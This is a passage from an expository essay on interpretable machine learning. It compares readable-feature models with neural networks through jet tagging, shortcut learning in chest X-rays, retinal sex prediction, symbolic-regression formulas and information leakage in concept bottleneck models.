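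Neeraj and Sarkar don't interpret the 0.106 as the accuracy a transformer would lose if it were trained without masses, because the altered jets were unlike the training data and a new network could learn to use other clues. Shuffling the masses reduced accuracy slightly more than removing them, which supports their caution. Legge and colleagues' experiment with the pair term also showed that a trained network can depend heavily on something that a new one would do almost as well without.

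Subtracting 0.106 from the gap of 0.146 therefore doesn't show that only 0.040 is real. A fair comparison would train a new transformer on jets without the masses, or let the readable model use them too.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech and colleagues (2018) found a more harmful shortcut in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*. They trained a network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai, a hospital in New York. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH X-rays. A network could therefore do well by recognising where an X-ray came from, and Zech and colleagues showed that networks can do this almost perfectly. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image.

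Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every other one, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. The pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals it was trained on and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. A readable model that used only signs of disease in the lungs could not have used the hospital as a clue, so it would have compared less favourably with the network on X-rays from the familiar hospitals than on those from the new one.

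*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images also contain fragile features. A small difference between scanners might alter such a feature even without a deliberate attack on the network.

### Telling a patient's sex from the eye

In other cases, a network finds a real difference that experts had missed. Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye. It distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors had not known how to do this. The result was the same for two groups of patients from different sources, so a quirk of one camera or clinic is an unlikely explanation. However, both sources had also supplied training photographs, so the test was less demanding than one using photographs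 from a new hospital.

Ilanchezian and colleagues later tried to explain the difference in *Interpretable Gender Classification from Retinal Fundus Images Using BagNets* (2021), using a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image. It was about as accurate as a standard network, so the information must be in local details. Most of the evidence came from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the macula, which provides sharp central vision.

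In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans to Determine Sex of Individuals*, Yamashita and colleagues (2020) tested measurements that people can define, including the shape of the optic disc, the angles of blood vessels and the colour around the disc. A weighted sum of these separated the sexes better than chance but much less well than Poplin and colleagues' network, though the sample was only 112 volunteers. The network's lead on this task seems to be real signal, and the known readable features recover only part of it. Researchers have some idea where in the image the rest is, but know less about what it consists of.

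### Accurate taggers with large uncertainties

Physicists train jet taggers on simulated jets and then use them on real ones. Where the simulation is wrong, a tagger's performance may change by an unknown amount. This is a systematic uncertainty, which collecting more data does not average away. The ATLAS Collaboration (2024), in *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector*, compared six taggers using about nine million training jets and a detailed simulation of the detector. These are four of them:

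| Tagger | AUC | Background rejection at 50% signal efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Flow Network (IRC-safe) | 0.894 | 24 |
| Network on 15 readable observables | 0.937 | 47 |
| Particle Flow Network | 0.950 | 93 |
| ParticleNet | 0.961 | 156 |

The ATLAS Collaboration then altered the simulated jets to reflect what physicists don't know precisely. They removed some particle tracks, shifted energies, and replaced one model of how jets form with another. They estimated each tagger's uncertainty from the change in its background rejection. Among the taggers that use lists of particles, those with higher rejection had larger uncertainty. A tagger that used jet images had low rejection and large uncertainty. Most of the uncertainty came from the theory of how quarks and gluons turn into particles, and much less from the detector.

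The published comparison of uncertainties leaves out the tagger with 15 observables, so it doesn't show directly that readable features are safer. The ATLAS Collaboration also call their uncertainty estimates approximate and unsuitable for a physics analysis. But they warn that accurate taggers may do worse on real jets than on simulated ones. Physicists can measure any drop in performance and correct their results for it, but the correction doesn't restore the lost background rejection.

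Readable features can also depend on the simulator. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2026) studied a small version of ParticleNet that separates quark jets from gluon jets. Its AUC was 0.902 on jets from the Pythia simulator and lower on jets from Herwig. Its activations varied most along a direction that tracked the number and variety of particles in the jet. The particle count is easy to understand, but simulators differ in how they model the faint radiation that affects it. In Furuichi and colleagues' comparison on top jets, the readable model and the transformer both scored about 0.016 lower in AUC with Herwig than with Pythia, a drop more than five times the gap between the two models on Pythia's jets.

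### What IRC-safe taggers gain and lose

A tagger that responds only to IRC-safe information should depend less on these uncertain details. Konar, Ngairangbam and colleagues (2025), in *Stable and Interpretable Jet Physics with IRC-Safe Equivariant Feature Extraction*, build this property into a network by updating its description $h_i$ of particle $i$ as

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j \omega_j\, f(h_i, h_j).$$

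The sum covers all particles within a fixed distance of particle $i$, and $\omega_j$ is particle $j$'s share of their total transverse momentum. As in N-subjettiness, weighting by momentum keeps the sum the same when a particle splits into parallel halves, and it gives very soft particles almost no influence. The fixed distance matters because a network that always used, say, the 16 nearest particles would drop one whenever another split. Many ordinary taggers also take the logarithm of each particle's momentum as input, which becomes large and negative for very soft particles.

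Konar and colleagues tested the benefit of IRC safety by adding soft particles to simulated quark and gluon jets. The performance of an ordinary network then varied considerably between training runs. An IRC-safe network varied less, and an IRC-safe network with built-in symmetry under rotations and shifts varied least. Energy flow polynomials also reproduced the main directions in the safe networks' activations much better than those in the ordinary network's, so the safe networks were easier to relate to known observables.

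The loss of accuracy can be large. In the ATLAS comparison, the Energy Flow Network was less sensitive than ParticleNet to the changes in the simulation, but it let through about four times as much background as the similar Particle Flow Network. It also did worse than the 15 observables, which IRC safety alone can't explain, because those observables are mostly IRC-safe quantities and combinations of them. The network's design probably also contributed.

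### Adjusting the gap

If researchers know about an artefact, they can remove it from the data and retrain both models. To catch artefacts that nobody has noticed, they can test both models on data from another hospital, detector or simulator. Suppose a network is 90% accurate and a readable model 80% accurate at the hospital that supplied the training data, but 84% and 79% at a new hospital. The gap has shrunk from ten points to five, and only the remaining five count against the readable features. Both models need the test because the readable model's accuracy can fall too.

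Whether fragile features count as real signal depends on how people will use the model. The accuracy they add is real if a network sorts holiday photographs and nobody tries to fool it. In a spam filter, where attackers adapt, most of that accuracy could soon vanish, so a comparison between a network and a model with human-readable features should use messages that spammers have rewritten to evade both.

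Where uncertainty affects the final result, it should be part of the score. In a particle search with $S$ signal jets and $B$ background jets after tagging, a common approximation for the discovery significance is

$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{B + (uB)^2}},$$

where $u$ is the relative uncertainty on the background. If $u$ is zero, this is the earlier formula, $S/\sqrt{B}$. If the uncertainty dominates, it becomes roughly $S/(uB)$. When both taggers in the ATLAS comparison keep half of the top jets, ParticleNet lets through 3.3 times less background than the network on 15 observables. In a search dominated by this uncertainty, ParticleNet would therefore lose its advantage if its relative uncertainty were 3.3 times as large. Many searches estimate their background from real collisions, which reduces the penalty. A tagger's lead in simulation can thus shrink a great deal in one analysis and survive almost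 intact in another.

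## Whether features that close the gap are still understandable

A spam filter that feeds 400 readable counts into a neural network might be as accurate as a network that reads the full text of each message. The filter's owner could explain each count and still not know why the filter blocked a particular email. Whether this is a success for readable features depends on what people need to do with the filter.

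People may want different things from understandable features, and a model can provide one without the others. They may want to state what each feature measures and how to compute it. They may want to predict the model's output, at least roughly, from the feature values. Or they may want to check those values themselves, for example by counting the links in a message.

### Seven observables and 488

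The four-particle sum that closed the gap for W bosons is only partly understandable. A physicist can write its rule on one line and say that it responds to jets with more than two prongs. But Vent and colleagues note that the detailed meaning of individual energy flow polynomials (EFPs) is "not yet associated with clear semantic concepts" and becomes more obscure as the graphs grow. On this task, physicists could avoid most of the obscurity by using the particle count instead.

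Predicting the output is much harder. The network that combines the seven observables has three layers of 300 units and about 183,000 adjustable numbers. Someone who knows all seven values for a jet still can't work out how W-like the network will rate it.

Physicists can check the model's inputs by comparing the distribution of each observable in real and simulated jets, and they can correct the simulation where the two differ. Faucett and colleagues give this as a main reason for wanting a small set of observables, since calibrating a few is simpler than calibrating the low-level input. The comparison also helps show whether a network's extra information is real or an artifact of the simulation. The particle count is the easiest feature to state, but it is not the easiest to check, because it is sensitive to the detector.

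The model with 488 inputs has an AUC 0.0007 higher than the smaller model's, but it is harder to understand. Its 486 EFPs come from 54 graphs and nine combinations of exponents. One general rule specifies how to compute each of them, but most have no known meaning. A classifier can also use the way two observables vary together, so a thorough check would have to cover 118,828 pairs of inputs, compared with 21 for the smaller model.

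### A formula for quark and gluon jets

Symbolic regression can replace the combining network with a formula. Vent and colleagues tried this on quark and gluon jets. They first trained a small network on a few observables, then used a program called PySR to search for formulas that reproduced its output. PySR keeps a population of formulas, alters and combines them, and favours those that are both accurate and short. PySR measures length by complexity, which counts every number, variable and operation, so $3x + a$ has a complexity of five.

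The first formulas used only the particle count. One of them, 17.7 divided by the count, had a complexity of three and an AUC of 0.839. Longer formulas had the same AUC because they ranked the jets in the same order. The extra terms only brought the scores closer to true probabilities.

They then offered PySR seven observables, and it found a formula of complexity 26 that uses five of them:

$$0.89\,\tanh^3\!\left(\frac{0.008\,C^2}{D^2\,(C-0.29)^2} - 0.008\,S\,r + \frac{0.56}{n}\right) + 0.061.$$

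A high value means that the jet looks like a quark jet. The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The five ingredients are

- $n$, the particle count divided by 100;
- $D$, which is large when a few particles carry most of the momentum;
- $C$, a sum over pairs of particles that combines their momenta and the angle between them;
- $S$, the diversity of particle types in the jet;
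- $r$, which describes how the energy spreads out from the jet's centre.

Some parts of this formula are easy to interpret. A jet with fewer particles gets a more quark-like score, as theory predicts, and the score can never exceed 0.951. Other parts are harder. By itself, a large $D$ points to a quark, but raising $D$ in the formula while keeping everything else fixed lowers the score. This is probably because $D$ and the particle count are strongly related, so the formula uses one to correct the other. The first term also grows without limit as $C$ approaches 0.29, so a jet with that value gets the highest possible score almost regardless of its other properties. This has no obvious physical reason and looks like an accident of the search, and a similar flaw in a network could go unnoticed.

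The formula matches the small network it was fitted to, but not ParticleNet-Lite, the network that receives the individual particles:

| Model | AUC on Pythia jets | AUC on Herwig jets |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with five observables | 0.874 | 0.801 |
| Small network on seven observables | 0.874 | 0.796 |
| ParticleNet-Lite on individual particles | 0.902 | 0.804 |

On jets from the Pythia simulator, which supplied the training data, the formula ranks 12.6% of quark and gluon pairs wrongly, compared with 9.8% for ParticleNet-Lite. It achieves 93% of ParticleNet-Lite's improvement over guessing. The tie with the small network makes the formula look slightly better than it should, because Vent and colleagues trained that network on unscaled inputs to match the formula's. Another network they trained on the same seven observables ranks 11.6% of pairs wrongly. About 1.0 of the 2.8 percentage points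 between the formula and ParticleNet-Lite therefore comes from the formula or the network it imitates, and about 1.8 points remain even with a better way of combining the observables.

The gap nearly disappears on jets from Herwig, which none of the three models had trained on. Most of ParticleNet-Lite's advantage may therefore depend on details of Pythia, although a network trained on Herwig jets might regain a lead on them.

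Vent and colleagues repeated the search at the same complexity, and the five formulas they list all have an AUC of 0.874 but look quite different. One raises an expression to the sixth power, and another divides by the cube of the particle count. Only one of the five has the spike at 0.29. A person can evaluate any of these formulas with a calculator and use it as a classifier, but its particular shape isn't a discovery about quarks and gluons.

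Removing parts of a formula can show which ones matter. Lin and Liu did this with a formula for Higgs boson decays that multiplies a pattern of angles by a factor containing two masses. Nearly all the formula's information came from the angles, so they based their physical interpretation on them and treated the mass factor as one of several possible choices.

### Concept scores that carry hidden information

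A concept bottleneck model learns how to compute each concept during training, whereas a formula's inputs have fixed definitions. The network usually gives each concept as a probability, such as 0.83 for "black wings", and the final step uses that number. The number can also contain information unrelated to wings, a problem called leakage. The model can then stay accurate even as its concepts lose their meaning.

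Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, then trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the true answer was always no. A second network predicted from only these two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. Since the true concepts were the same for every picture, it should have been right half the time, but was right 69% of the time.

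The probabilities leak information because they depend on how closely a picture resembles a 4 or a 5. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even two very small probabilities can help distinguish a 9 from a 0. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the probabilities largely preserved each picture's position along the direction in which the digits varied most. That position alone was enough to tell odd digits from even ones 86% of the time.

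Meaningless concepts work too. Mahinpei and colleagues divided pictures of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 by random rules about their pixels and treated each division as a concept. They then predicted whether the digit was even:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

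A network that used the pixels directly was 99% accurate. The probabilities for 100 random concepts therefore preserved most of the useful information in the picture.

Leakage is worse when an important concept is missing. In another experiment, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two. If the signs of those two agree, the answer is certain. If they differ, the answer depends on the third number, so a model that uses only the two signs can be at most 75% accurate. When Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concepts and the final answer together, the model was more than 90% accurate. Its two concept scores also contained information about the third number, so a person who read them as the signs of the first two would have misunderstood the model.

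### Remedies and what they cost

Training the concepts before the final task doesn't prevent leakage, since the digit model was trained that way and still leaked. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept, but the slot didn't reliably learn it. Removing the correlations between concept scores also failed, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

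A more direct remedy is to round every probability to yes or no. In the table above, rounding lowers accuracy by 14 percentage points with 100 concepts, and the rounded values still contain more information than random concepts should provide. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that probabilities contain and rounded values lack. This definition is useful for measuring the benefit of rounding, but it excludes any leakage that remains in the rounded values.

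Rounding can fail completely on the standard bird photographs because each species has its own combination of concept labels. A network that recognises the species first can get every rounded value right, and the values still identify the species. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted networks to small patches of the picture, the scores for wings, tails and bodies often responded to the head instead. In another common type of model, covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed its concept score. So even when a person can see in the photograph that the wing is black, the score for that concept may not depend on the wing.

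Some newer designs change the model's structure. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) splits one decision into a tree of smaller ones, each with its own concepts. An ordinary bottleneck can stay accurate with random concepts once it has about as many of them as there are numbers in the image's representation. The tree needs that many for every decision, so preserving accuracy with random concepts takes many more. This makes leakage harder but doesn't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

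*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a stricter test, which replaces each training picture's concept labels with those of another picture chosen at random, then retrains the model. The labels reveal nothing about the picture or the answer, so a model that still predicts well must be getting information some other way, a problem called leakage. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while a common type of model that uses continuous concept scores leaked strongly.

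Parisini and Chakraborti (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead measure how much more information a predicted concept contains about the answer than the true concept does. They find that this measure, together with a similar one for pairs of concepts, strongly predicts how a model behaves when people correct its concepts. Correction is one of the main attractions of these models. A doctor who sees that a model has missed a bone spur can set that concept to "yes" and get a new answer. But if the model's score for that concept also contained hidden information, the correction erases it, and as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes, accuracy may fall.

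A low leakage score can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept model on artificial data. One scored 0.002 for leakage to the answer, while the others scored between 0.05 and 0.11. That model's concepts leaked almost nothing because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

Yes-or-no concepts often lower accuracy, and Alshami and colleagues found that they can also make a model harder to train. Training a model to predict its concepts more accurately reduced leakage, which suggests that leakage comes partly from poor concept prediction.

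### A defence of leakage

Some researchers doubt that leakage always needs fixing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. A model designed to prevent leakage was 47.6% accurate on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed numbers reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well.

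The second model also responded properly when people corrected its concepts, because Espinosa Zarlenga trained it to give the right answer even after someone had replaced all its concept scores with the true values. This training required the unnamed numbers to add information the concepts lacked, not duplicate them. For each species, the five inputs with the largest weights were nearly the same in the two models, with an average overlap of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for two copies of the leakage-free model with different random starting points.

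This is good evidence that unnamed information needn't corrupt the named concepts if training keeps them apart, but it doesn't make the whole model readable. Hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the difference in accuracy means the two models disagree on at least a quarter of the photographs. Someone who knew only the 22 concepts often couldn't predict the more accurate model's answer. The experiment therefore supports using such models, but their extra accuracy comes from the unnamed numbers rather than from readable features.

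### What people do with a simple model

Even a model that passes all three tests may not help the people who use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments on this with 3,800 participants. They estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two or eight features. Some participants could see how the model weighted its features, and others saw only its predictions. The models were otherwise functionally identical, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the models were presented.

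Participants who saw a clear model with two features were best at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely than other participants did. Seeing the inside of a model also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. In one test case, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded people and distracted them from how unusual the apartment was.

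These results show that predicting what a model will do and recognising when it is wrong are separate abilities. To predict its output, people need to understand the model, but to recognise an error they also need to know about apartments and pay attention to the case at hand. The participants were members of the public who judged one apartment at a time, whereas the engineers who found data errors in Rudin's power-grid project knew the equipment.
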